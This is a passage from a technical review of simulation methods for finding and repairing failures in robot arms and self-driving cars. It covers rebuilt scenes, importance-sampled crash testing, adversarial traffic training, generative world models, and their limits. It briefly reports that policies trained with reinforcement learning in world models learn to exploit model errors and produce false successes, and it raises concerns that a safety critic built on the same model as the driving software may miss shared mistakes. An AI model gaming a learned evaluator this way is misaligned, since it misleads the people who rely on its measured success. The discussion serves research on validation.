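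F4R therefore depends on someone having already solved a similar problem. MimicGen can adapt a known push to a new angle, but if the drawer were jammed and had to be lifted before being pushed, none of the 26 successful rollouts would contain the right movement.

### Targeted scenes versus more scenes

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, gives stronger evidence for targeting. Its robot plans a sequence of skills, such as pushing or picking up, using a model that predicts the result of each. When a skill has an unexpected result, the system rebuilds the scene and creates 20 new ones with the same relations between objects, such as several objects inside a box. It chooses actions for which the model's predictions are least certain and retrains the model on the results.

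In simulated tests of tidying a table, retraining raised the robot's success rate from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 general examples to the original training data instead raised it only to 16%. This advantage over the alternative is much larger than F4R's, but the alternative was also weaker, because the 2,000 examples resembled the 40,000 that the model had already trained on. The broad randomisation in the F4R tests at least varied the task the robot was failing at.

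Huang and colleagues also use a more informative check on the rebuilt scene. They repeat the failed action in the simulator and compare the outcome with the real one. If the outcomes match, the prediction model was wrong and simulated data can help. If they differ, the simulator is wrong about something that matters, and the system doesn't use that failure for retraining. F4R checks only whether the policy fails often enough, so it can't distinguish a faithful copy of the scene from one that is difficult for some other reason.

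### How exact the copy has to be

Yu and colleagues tested how well their rebuilt scenes predict real performance. They trained 24 policies, three for each of eight tasks, on different numbers of demonstrations, then compared each policy's success in the simulator with its success on the real arm. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives 0.58, so simulated success accounts for a little over half of the variation in real success.

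Simulated and real success rates differed by 20 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a lot between tasks. For the drawer, it was no more than five points. The best policy for hanging a cup on a rack succeeded 80% of the time in reality and 20% in the simulator. For the bowls, training on 50 demonstrations instead of 30 raised real success from 50% to 80% but lowered simulated success from 78% to 51%, so choosing between those two policies by their simulated results would have meant picking the worse one.

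Training scenes may not need to be such close copies. Huang and colleagues replaced real objects with simple shapes of about the right size, and their robot still succeeded about 80% of the time in the real world. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a digital twin, an exact copy of one real scene, with digital cousins, which are similar scenes with different objects and layouts. In the original real scene, policies trained on the cousins succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on the twin. Policies apparently tend to memorise an exact copy, and Yu and colleagues vary each rebuilt failure to prevent this.

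*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automatically rebuilds a tabletop scene from one video, at about five minutes per object, and then generates cousins, which have new objects, layouts or tasks. When the task was to put away a marker pen, a policy trained only on the exact copy never succeeded in rearranged scenes, while one trained on varied layouts succeeded 16% of the time. New shapes helped more. In the real world, training on varied pots raised success with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points.

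SimFoundry prepares a robot for changes that might happen, whereas F4R starts from a failure that has already happened and corrects it. The two could be combined, because F4R varies the drawer's position but keeps using the same drawer, and a cousin generator could supply drawers with different handles and depths. Ranawaka and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of real data raised the real-world success rate with the marker from 60% to 92%.

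The company World Labs reports in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) that policies trained only in rebuilt and varied scenes, with no real training data, each ran for an hour on real robots without human help. One of the five tasks was routing a power cord around a refrigerator, which is hard to simulate because cords bend. However, an hour is a short test. If each attempt took a minute, 60 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

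Another option is to correct the simulator's errors on the real robot. *TwinRL* (2026) uses a digital twin to guide reinforcement learning, which continues on a real arm in parts of the workspace that no demonstration covered. Training then includes real friction and contact, but the arm also makes its mistakes on real objects, which F4R avoids.

### What the F4R tests leave open

The failure conditions in the test came from the same failures that F4R trained around, whereas broad randomisation had to prepare the policy for many kinds of change. Testing on known failures is a fair way to judge a repair meant to prevent them, but it shows little about how the arm would handle a failure nobody had recorded. F4R also did best in ordinary conditions, so its narrow practice doesn't seem to have made the policy worse overall, but those conditions involved the same objects on the same bench.

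The failures weren't rare in the experiments either. The original policy failed 59 of the 80 trials in failure conditions and 30 of the 80 in ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues could also recreate a failure by turning the drawer whenever they wanted another test. If a failure happens once and nobody can restage it, the repair can only be tested in the rebuilt scene, and for some tasks the simulator was wrong by 50 points or more.

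All four tasks take place on a table, mostly with rigid objects that stay still until the arm touches them. Transparent and very thin objects are difficult to scan. Yu and colleagues haven't tested F4R on soft objects, robots that move around or scenes in which other things move. A simulation of the Phoenix collisions would need a moving tow truck and pickup, and other drivers who react when the robotaxi deviates from the recording.

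## Searching a simulator for crashes: dense reinforcement learning

Unlike F4R, a simulator with moving traffic can reveal failures that nobody has recorded, but only slowly if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. In one such simulator, a driving program crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres each.

Researchers can speed up the search by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous encounters and could then measure a car's crash rate in far fewer runs (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Others have since used similar methods to train the car itself.

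### Importance sampling

A car crashes more often in the simulator's dangerous traffic than it would on the road, so the raw crash count overstates the risk. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each crash.

Let x be everything that happens in one run, p(x) its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The crash probability is the total probability of all the runs that end in a crash:

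P(crash) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ q(x) W(x), summed over runs with a crash, where W(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The last sum is the average weight over the altered runs, counting a run without a crash as zero. The weight W is a product with one factor for each decision the other vehicles make. If a vehicle would naturally cut in once in 10,000 similar situations and the altered version does so half the time, each cut-in contributes a factor of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

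Suppose the true crash probability is one in a million runs, and engineers want to know it to within 10% (one standard error). In ordinary traffic, the variance of a single run is about 10⁻⁶, and the standard error has to be 10⁻⁷. The number of runs needed is the variance divided by the square of the standard error:

n = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁷)² = 100 million

Now suppose the altered traffic causes a crash in one run in 100, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001. The average is still 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, but the variance is much smaller:

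variance = 0.01 × 0.0001² − (10⁻⁶)² = 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹

n = 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ / (10⁻⁷)² = 9,900

This is the ideal case, in which all crashes have the same weight. If a few crashes have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate needs more runs.

### When one kind of crash never appears

The formula is correct only if q(x) is above zero for every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic. Suppose 70% of real crashes involve a vehicle cutting in and 30% involve a vehicle hitting the car from behind, but the altered traffic never produces the second kind. The estimate then settles at 0.7 in a million instead of one in a million. The standard error still shrinks with more runs, because it reflects only the crashes that occurred in the simulation, so the engineers grow more confident in a number that is too low.

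One possible check is that the weights of all runs, with or without a crash, should average 1. But if only the rear-end crashes are missing, the average falls short by 0.0000003, which is too little to notice.

Producing the missing crash very rarely is hardly better than never producing it. If it happens once in ten million altered runs, it has a weight of 3, and a test of 9,900 runs has about a 0.1% chance of including one. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but about 999 tests in 1,000 will miss the crash, and their estimates are likely to be about 30% too low. The remaining test will include it and give an estimate about 300 times too high.

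### Learning only from critical moments

To make the altered traffic efficient, a program has to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make these decisions. They had to overcome the gradient noise from uneventful driving, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. According to Liu and Feng, standard ways of rebalancing training data usually work for imbalances below 1,000 to one, but in driving the imbalance often exceeds a million to one.

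Dense reinforcement learning cuts the uneventful moments out of training. A moment s is uncritical if every action the surrounding vehicles could take leads to the same expected reward v. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the network chooses action a. The moment's average contribution to the gradient is then

Σₐ π(a | s) · v · ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s) = v ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = v ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Dropping the moment therefore removes noise without changing the gradient on average. In practice, Feng and colleagues kept the moments when a deliberately cautious formula gave some chance of a crash within about a second.

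The program then joins the remaining moments. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. The simulator makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so 28 uneventful steps separated the two manoeuvres. Once the program removes those steps, credit for the crash passes directly from the lane change back to the cut-in.

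Feng and colleagues compared dense reinforcement learning with ordinary reinforcement learning on a simple task. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and received 20 points whenever the car crashed. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

### Training traffic that measures the crash rate

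Causing as many crashes as possible is a poor way to measure a crash rate, because the network may settle on a few kinds of crash. For the measurement, Feng and colleagues let the network control a single number: the probability that the most threatening vehicle nearby makes a dangerous manoeuvre at that moment. Otherwise the traffic behaved naturally. The network's reward was

r = −W_π(x) · W_b(x) after a crash, and 0 otherwise

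W_π is the crash's weight under the traffic the network is learning to produce, and W_b is its weight under the traffic used to collect the training data. The penalty's average over that data equals the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change, so a higher reward means a more efficient test.

When the network collected its own data, it could also avoid penalties by no longer causing certain crashes. Traffic trained this way produced more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. Under this rule, if the network makes a recorded crash less likely, W_π rises and so does the penalty. They also kept the network's output between 0.001 and 0.999, so it could never rule out the vehicle's natural behaviour.

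### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

Feng and colleagues modelled ordinary traffic on large recordings of driving from University of Michigan programmes. On a simulated two-lane highway, the altered traffic made the tested car crash about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic did. To check the correction, they ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The weighted crash rates from the altered traffic matched the rates in those tests, both overall and for each type of crash.

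The table shows the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. The figures for ordinary traffic on the test tracks are calculated, because driving that many laps was not feasible.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
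| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on two test tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio. The car braked and steered as if they were real, but hitting one caused no damage. Because the car received the positions directly, these tests evaluated its driving decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

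The largest speed-ups also came from simplified traffic. Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models on the tracks because they expected the detailed ones to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. A speed-up of about a thousandfold is therefore the better estimate for realistic traffic.

Even a precise estimate applies only to the simulated traffic. The models covered moving vehicles and road layouts but left out factors such as weather, and a pickup towed backwards would appear only if somebody had added one. In later work from the same group, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense learning to correct for differences between the car being tested and the stand-in models used to help design the traffic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses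 records of human crashes to create risky traffic scenarios.

### CAT: training the car on generated attacks

Testing a policy can expose its weaknesses, but does not by itself fix them. *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), fed generated attacks back into training. "Adversarial" means that another vehicle's path is chosen to make the policy fail.

CAT starts with a nine-second recording of real traffic from a public Waymo data set. It keeps the first second and changes what one other vehicle, the opponent, does in the remaining eight. A traffic prediction model proposes 32 paths for the opponent, each with a probability. CAT compares them with the last five paths the policy took in the same scene, and gives path i the score

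score(i) = P(i) × Σⱼ P(j) × 0.99^k

P(i) is the probability of the opponent's path, and P(j) is the probability of the policy's j-th recent path. k is the time step at which the two paths collide, and the term is zero if they don't. CAT picks the opponent path with the highest score, trains the policy in the resulting scene by reinforcement learning, and moves on to another recording.

Suppose the policy's five recent paths are equally likely. An opponent's path with a probability of 0.10 that hits two of them at step 20 scores 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.033. A less likely path, with a probability of 0.02, that hits all five at step 10 scores 0.018. CAT would choose the first path, which is more natural but less certain to cause a crash.

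"Closed-loop" here means the attacks change as the policy learns. The opponent follows a fixed path during each run and doesn't react to the car, so this isn't closed-loop simulation in the usual sense.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, both with the recorded traffic and with attacks generated by CAT. They compared CAT with training on the recordings alone, on attacks written as fixed rules, and on attacks generated once before training.

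| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Share of route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated beforehand | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic, and the car got as far along its route as before. The policy trained on rule-based attacks also crashed less, but it covered less of the route, a sign that it was too cautious. Attacks generated before training reduced crashes much less than attacks updated during training.

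A policy that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is still far from ready for the road, although the researchers picked scenes with complex interactions. CAT uses no importance weights, so its crash rate under attack doesn't indicate how many crashes a car would have per mile. The test attacks also came from the same generator as the training attacks, and *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that policies tend to do best against the kind of attack they trained on.

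### ADV-0, a successor with broader tests

CAT's opponent looks only for collisions, and the model that proposes its paths never changes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a successor, ADV-0, that changes both. Its opponent tries to reduce the policy's total reward, so it can also expose failures such as stalling at a junction or leaving the route. In theory, the best opponent chooses path y with a probability proportional to

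p(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

where p(y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic and J(y) is the reward the policy would earn against it. If two paths are equally natural and one would cost the policy τ more reward, the opponent chooses that one about 2.7 times as often. With a very small τ, the opponent almost always picks the worst case, and the policy learned less well, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With a large τ, the attacks became little better than domain randomisation.

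As the policy improves, ADV-0 retrains the path generator. It compares pairs of proposed paths, estimates which would lower the current policy's reward more, and makes the generator more likely to propose that one. A penalty keeps the generator close to the original traffic model.

The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, and tested them in five kinds of traffic. The table shows average crash rates.

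| Training | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | All five kinds of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 32.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 24.0% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 did better than those trained with CAT even against CAT's own attacks, so their advantage doesn't come only from familiarity with the test. The researchers also searched real recordings for dangerous or unusual scenes. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for recordings alone. A collision doesn't count as a near miss, so a policy could lower this figure by crashing instead, but the average smallest time to collision also rose, from 0.83 seconds with CAT to 0.99 with ADV-0.

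The paper also gives a lower limit on how well the policy will do in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − [γ V √2 / (1 − γ)] × √D

J_real and J_adv are the expected rewards in real traffic and under attack, V is the highest possible value of a situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and D measures how far the attacks are from ordinary traffic. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99, V = 50 and D = 0.01, the formula subtracts 700 from a reward of at most about 50, so the limit guarantees nothing. The evidence for ADV-0 therefore comes from its experiments, all run in a simulator. Extending it to policies that drive from camera images would require generated camera scenes.

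### Crashes nobody could avoid

The main objection to adversarial training is that the opponent may behave as no driver would, or cause a crash that no driver could avoid. For example, a vehicle in the next lane can swerve into the car's side. If every action ends in a crash, the policy gets the same penalty whatever it does and cannot learn which action is better. It may also learn that the safest choice is to drive slowly or hardly at all.

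In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested for unavoidable crashes by replacing the car with a rule-based expert driver that knows exactly where every vehicle will go. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The researchers then trained the path generator to prefer solvable attacks. Unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1% of all the paths the generator proposed. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with the smallest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds both before and after training.

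The 4% figure probably understates the problem. It covers all 32 proposed paths in each scene, but CAT trains on the one most likely to cause a crash, and unsolvable paths may be more common among the paths it selects. The test is also imperfect. An expert that knows the future can escape situations that a real car would recognise too late, and a rule-based expert may fail where a more skilful driver would succeed.

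Removing unsolvable attacks lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic only slightly, from 16.0% with CAT to 14.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The rate fell to 11.8% when Mei and colleagues also chose training scenes according to how likely the current policy was to fail in them. With both changes, the car completed 79.3% of its route, compared with 75.7% for CAT, so it didn't avoid crashes by driving too cautiously. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) objects that methods like CAT may bias training towards worst cases without showing which sequences of scenes produce lasting improvement.

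### How far attacks may stray from ordinary traffic

A solvable attack can still be unrealistic. CAT limits this by multiplying each path's score by its natural probability. ADV-0 and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between altered and ordinary traffic:

D = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

Suppose drivers make a certain manoeuvre in 0.1% of encounters. If the opponent makes it in 10% of them, D is about 0.37, and if it makes it every time, D is 6.9. If the manoeuvre has zero probability in the traffic model, D is infinite even if the opponent makes it only once in 1,000 encounters. The opponent can therefore make rare manoeuvres common, but it can't add ones that have zero probability in the model.

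This protection depends on the traffic model, which learns mainly from ordinary driving. The model may give almost no probability to a strange but real event, such as a pickup being towed backwards, and the penalty would then discourage the opponent from producing it. *RCG* (2025) partly addresses this by using real crashes to guide the opponent's behaviour, but this helps only with the kinds of crash on record.

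### Learning from near misses

Near misses largely avoid the problem of unsolvable scenes, because the car did avoid a collision in each one. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the car and its opponent in turn, and pushes the opponent to produce near misses instead of collisions.

The Michigan group has moved from testing to training. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests, and training on both works better than training on crashes alone. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its Mcity test track but doesn't say what it measured, and a picture caption gives the figure as "up to 90%".

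Henry Liu, who leads the work, describes a seesaw problem that this training should reduce. After engineers find a failure and train on simulated variations of it, another form of the same failure or a completely new one later appears. Training on near misses as well as crashes lets a policy practise manoeuvres that already work, instead of only learning from its mistakes.

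## Generating scenes no car has met: the Waymo World Model

Simulated traffic in adversarial training consists mostly of positions and speeds, and includes only the kinds of vehicle that someone has added. A generative world model can also produce camera images, including images of things no car in the fleet has recorded. Waymo (2026) announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February. Its demonstrations include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. Another shows a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, much like the towed pickup in Phoenix, except that the pickup was moving.

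### From general video to cameras and lidar

Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model built by Google DeepMind. As Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe it, a person types a description of a place and then moves through it while the model generates 24 frames a second. Each new frame depends on the earlier frames, the description and the latest action:

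oₜ₊₁ ~ W(o₁, …, oₜ; aₜ; L)

Here o is a frame, a is an action, L is the text, and ~ means that the model W samples the next frame from a range of possible ones.

According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road recordings. A network trained this way learns to produce scenes like those recordings, so if they contain no elephants, it cannot learn how an elephant looks or walks. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can show things the fleet has never encountered.

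Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar scans that match the camera images. Its cars combine data from both sensors, so if the cameras showed an elephant 20 metres ahead while the lidar showed an empty road, the policy would receive contradictory data that real sensors rarely produce. The simulated lidar of an elephant is probably less certain than the camera images, because Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned one and the model has to combine what videos show of elephants with what lidar recordings show of other objects.

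Generating each frame also helps when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. A scene rebuilt from Gaussian splats, like those in F4R, contains only what the cameras saw. If the car moves over a lane, it may need a view of the far side of a parked van, where the rebuilt scene has a hole or a smear. Waymo says its model keeps the picture realistic because it can generate what is missing. The generated parts are plausible rather than recorded, so the model might show an empty pavement behind the van where a child was standing.

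### Three controls and dashcam videos

Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. They can replay a recorded drive with different driving actions, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can edit the scene layout by altering the road and traffic lights, placing other road users and setting how they behave. They can also use text to change the weather or time of day, or to request an entirely new scene.

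These controls leave different amounts of the scene to the model. To recreate the Phoenix pickup with the layout control, an engineer could specify its path behind the tow truck, and the model would only have to draw it. With a text prompt, the model would also have to generate the movement, and it could send the pickup the wrong way if it had learned that vehicles travel in the direction they face. Waymo's driving software mispredicted the pickup's path, so a simulator that made the same mistake would hide the failure.

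The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would detect. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results, because the scene comes from real footage. But a dashcam usually points forwards, so the model has to generate most of the side and rear views, as well as the lidar data.

Long scenes are harder to generate, partly because each frame builds on earlier ones and errors accumulate. If each second of generated driving had a 2% chance of introducing a serious mistake, about 85% of eight-second scenes would be free of one, but only about 30% of one-minute scenes would be. Waymo has a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow street, but gives no error rate for either.

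Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that Genie 3 often produces legible text only if the prompt supplies it, which could matter for road signs, and that interactions between several independent agents remain a research problem. Waymo's further training may have reduced these weaknesses. Google DeepMind released a preview of the next version on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists interactions between agents as a challenge, along with objects that change or drift over time.

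### Closed-loop simulation and the Waymo Critic

In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings react to what the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that cuts across three freeway lanes. In a replay, the traffic behind follows its recorded path even if the Waymo car brakes hard, and might drive through it. In a closed loop, the driver behind responds by braking or changing lanes. Reinforcement learning needs such reactions because the policy learns from the consequences of actions that the recorded car never took.

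An AI system called the Waymo Critic then looks for bad driving in the millions of miles Waymo's cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks whether the cars drive safely, obey traffic law, turn smoothly and brake comfortably, so engineers can concentrate on the most complicated cases.

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model. Waymo adapts a large version of that model to each job, then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the adapted versions. Sharing a model makes it easier to spread improvements, but it could also spread mistakes. If all three misjudged how a towed vehicle moves, the simulator would show the wrong movement, the driving software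 would respond well to that movement, and the Critic would not flag a problem. The February announcement doesn't explain how the Genie-based model fits into this arrangement, so it is unclear how far the problem applies to it.

### What Waymo uses for training and for testing

Waymo described two training loops in December 2025. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the simulator. The outer loop starts on the road. The Critic flags poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data.

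Waymo then runs the improved policy in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. The company releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo says it both trains and tests in simulation, but it is less specific about how it uses the World Model. In its announcement, Waymo says that simulating nearly impossible events prepares the driving software for them and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the scenes as training material for the software. Waymo doesn't say how many generated scenes go into training or how much they improve the policy. Testing the policy on an elephant scene could reveal a weakness without changing the policy, whereas training on the scene would also teach the policy any mistake in the elephant's behaviour.

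### The evidence Waymo has given

*Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, published by The Decoder, pointed out that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The evidence consists of selected videos. Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks showed its highest level of realism to date, but gave no figures. It also pointed to its safety record, but that record, like Tesla's, doesn't show how much any one part of the system contributed.

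Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) also quotes two critics. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, says that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies don't test enough. Koopman asks where the ground truth is when one AI system learns from another. Waabi, another self-driving company, reports a realism score of 99.7% from paired tests, which compare how its vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Paired tests are the right kind of measurement, but the figure is the company's own, and each test needs a real event to compare with the simulated one.

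Generating a realistic flood scene also doesn't show that a driving policy can handle a flood. About ten weeks after the announcement, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Comparing generated and real trials: Veo

Google DeepMind has published measurements for a similar model that simulates robot arms. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The resulting model uses the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next. It generates all four views as one tiled image, which helps keep them consistent.

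They used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, a vision-language-action model that controls a pair of arms. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The researchers also ran the same tests on real robots. Including later experiments, they carried out more than 1,600 real trials.

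The simulator ranked the policies well but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. To measure errors in ranking, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order

R is a real success rate and n is the number of policies or conditions. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 20%. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so each contributes 0.10. The third contributes zero, so the MMRV is about 0.07. An engineer could use this simulator to avoid the worst policy, but not to find out how often the best one fails.

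Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to change the overhead view, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo generated the views from the other three cameras. The researchers also built matching scenes in the real world. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more, and unfamiliar objects most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though with four kinds of change these figures rest on only a handful of data points.

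The generated videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a banana, which was more familiar. Engineers could respond by collecting demonstrations with unfamiliar objects.

The researchers generated scenes with hazards to look for dangerous behaviour. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The same things happened when they restaged these scenes with props. Such tests can find a hazard before anyone gets hurt, but a few reproduced examples don't show how many hazards the simulator missed or how many of its warnings were false.

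Small objects and contact caused errors. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, an error researchers call a hallucination. A person judging the video can discard that attempt, but an automatic training program might not.

### Training an arm on imagined attempts: Ctrl-World

*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used generated attempts for training as well as testing. Its world model learned from 95,599 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes, including about 19,000 failed attempts. It generates the views from two fixed cameras and one on the wrist, one second at a time. The policy plans its next actions from the generated images, and the model then generates the result, so the whole attempt can take place without a robot.

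Two features help keep the attempt realistic. The wrist view shows whether the gripper is touching an object, which reduces errors such as a bowl jumping into the gripper without contact. The model also receives seven earlier frames, each with the arm's position, so when the arm returns to a place, the model can reuse what was there before.

Guo and colleagues compared three policies in real and generated trials that began with the same images. The real and generated results matched well on whether a policy followed the instruction, for example by reaching for the right object, but less well on whether it completed the task, where the model tended to predict too few successes. The model simulated collisions, sliding and rotation imprecisely, and it sometimes failed to show the robot trying again after a mistake.

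For training, the researchers generated 400 attempts per task, varying the behaviour by rewording the instructions or changing the arm's starting position. People kept the 25 to 50 that looked successful, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate them. On tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, its average success rate rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

The gain is large, but it is in the part of the task that the world model simulates best. An approximate video is enough to teach a policy that "the cloth" means the glove, but it may not be enough to teach how hard to push a stiff drawer. Guo and colleagues expect that their model isn't accurate enough to improve how well the robot physically carries out instructions it already knows.

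Keeping only apparent successes can also concentrate the model's mistakes, especially when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of the 400 action sequences would work on a real robot, and the model wrongly shows success for 5% of the other 380, producing 19 false successes. Even if the model shows all 20 real successes correctly, 19 of the 39 attempts that people keep would teach the policy actions that fail.

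Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it searches for whatever earns a reward. *WoVR* (2026) describes generated attempts in which errors build up until the world model shows success where the real robot would have failed. A policy trained on these attempts learns to produce the false success. *WoVR* therefore starts attempts close to the decisive moment, such as just before contact, so that fewer errors build up first. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a second model that scores each attempt for hallucination, and the score determines how much the attempt counts in training.

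### World models that expect a safe ending

For driving, leaving out the crash is a more dangerous mistake. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of two existing models, Vista and GEM, on real dashcam recordings from shortly before collisions. The models often generated futures without a collision. They had learned from ordinary driving data, in which drivers nearly always avoid a crash, even in risky encounters.

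*StressDream* (2026) similarly reports that a driving model without collision data couldn't produce plausible collisions, even when researchers steered its output towards them, until they trained it further on collisions.

This optimism matters when a program uses the model to choose between possible paths. The survivorship study scores each path roughly as follows:

R = S × (weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort)

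S is close to 1 if the generated future contains no collision and much lower if it contains one. Suppose a car ahead is braking. Keeping speed scores 1 for all three qualities if there is no crash, while braking scores an average of 0.8. If the model generates a crash and S falls to 0.1, keeping speed scores at most 0.1 and the program chooses to brake. The program chooses to keep speed if the model leaves out the crash, because that option then scores 1.

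To correct the bias, the researchers trained a model on a roughly equal mixture of routine driving and clips from an accident collection. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contain other road users. A pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image, so a plain average mostly reflects road and sky.

The new model predicted collisions more faithfully in 100 accident scenes, with predictions starting between half a second and two seconds before impact. Because it had trained on far more crashes than a car would meet, the researchers also tested it on 150 routine clips and report a relatively low rate of false collisions. This check is essential because a policy trained in a simulated world where crashes happen constantly could learn to brake when there is no danger.

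The researchers then pulled a dummy pedestrian on a cart across the path of a research van in Wisconsin and used the recordings to test how the model chose between paths. The model had never trained on images from that van. A person drove the van at low speed, so the test showed how well the model chose but not how a car would behave under its control.

Genie 3's broader training may make the Waymo World Model less prone to this bias. But Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving, and if it trained mostly on uneventful fleet recordings, some of the bias could have returned. General video could also introduce the opposite bias, because people are more likely to share a video of an elephant charging than of one standing still.

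### Checking an event that nobody has recorded

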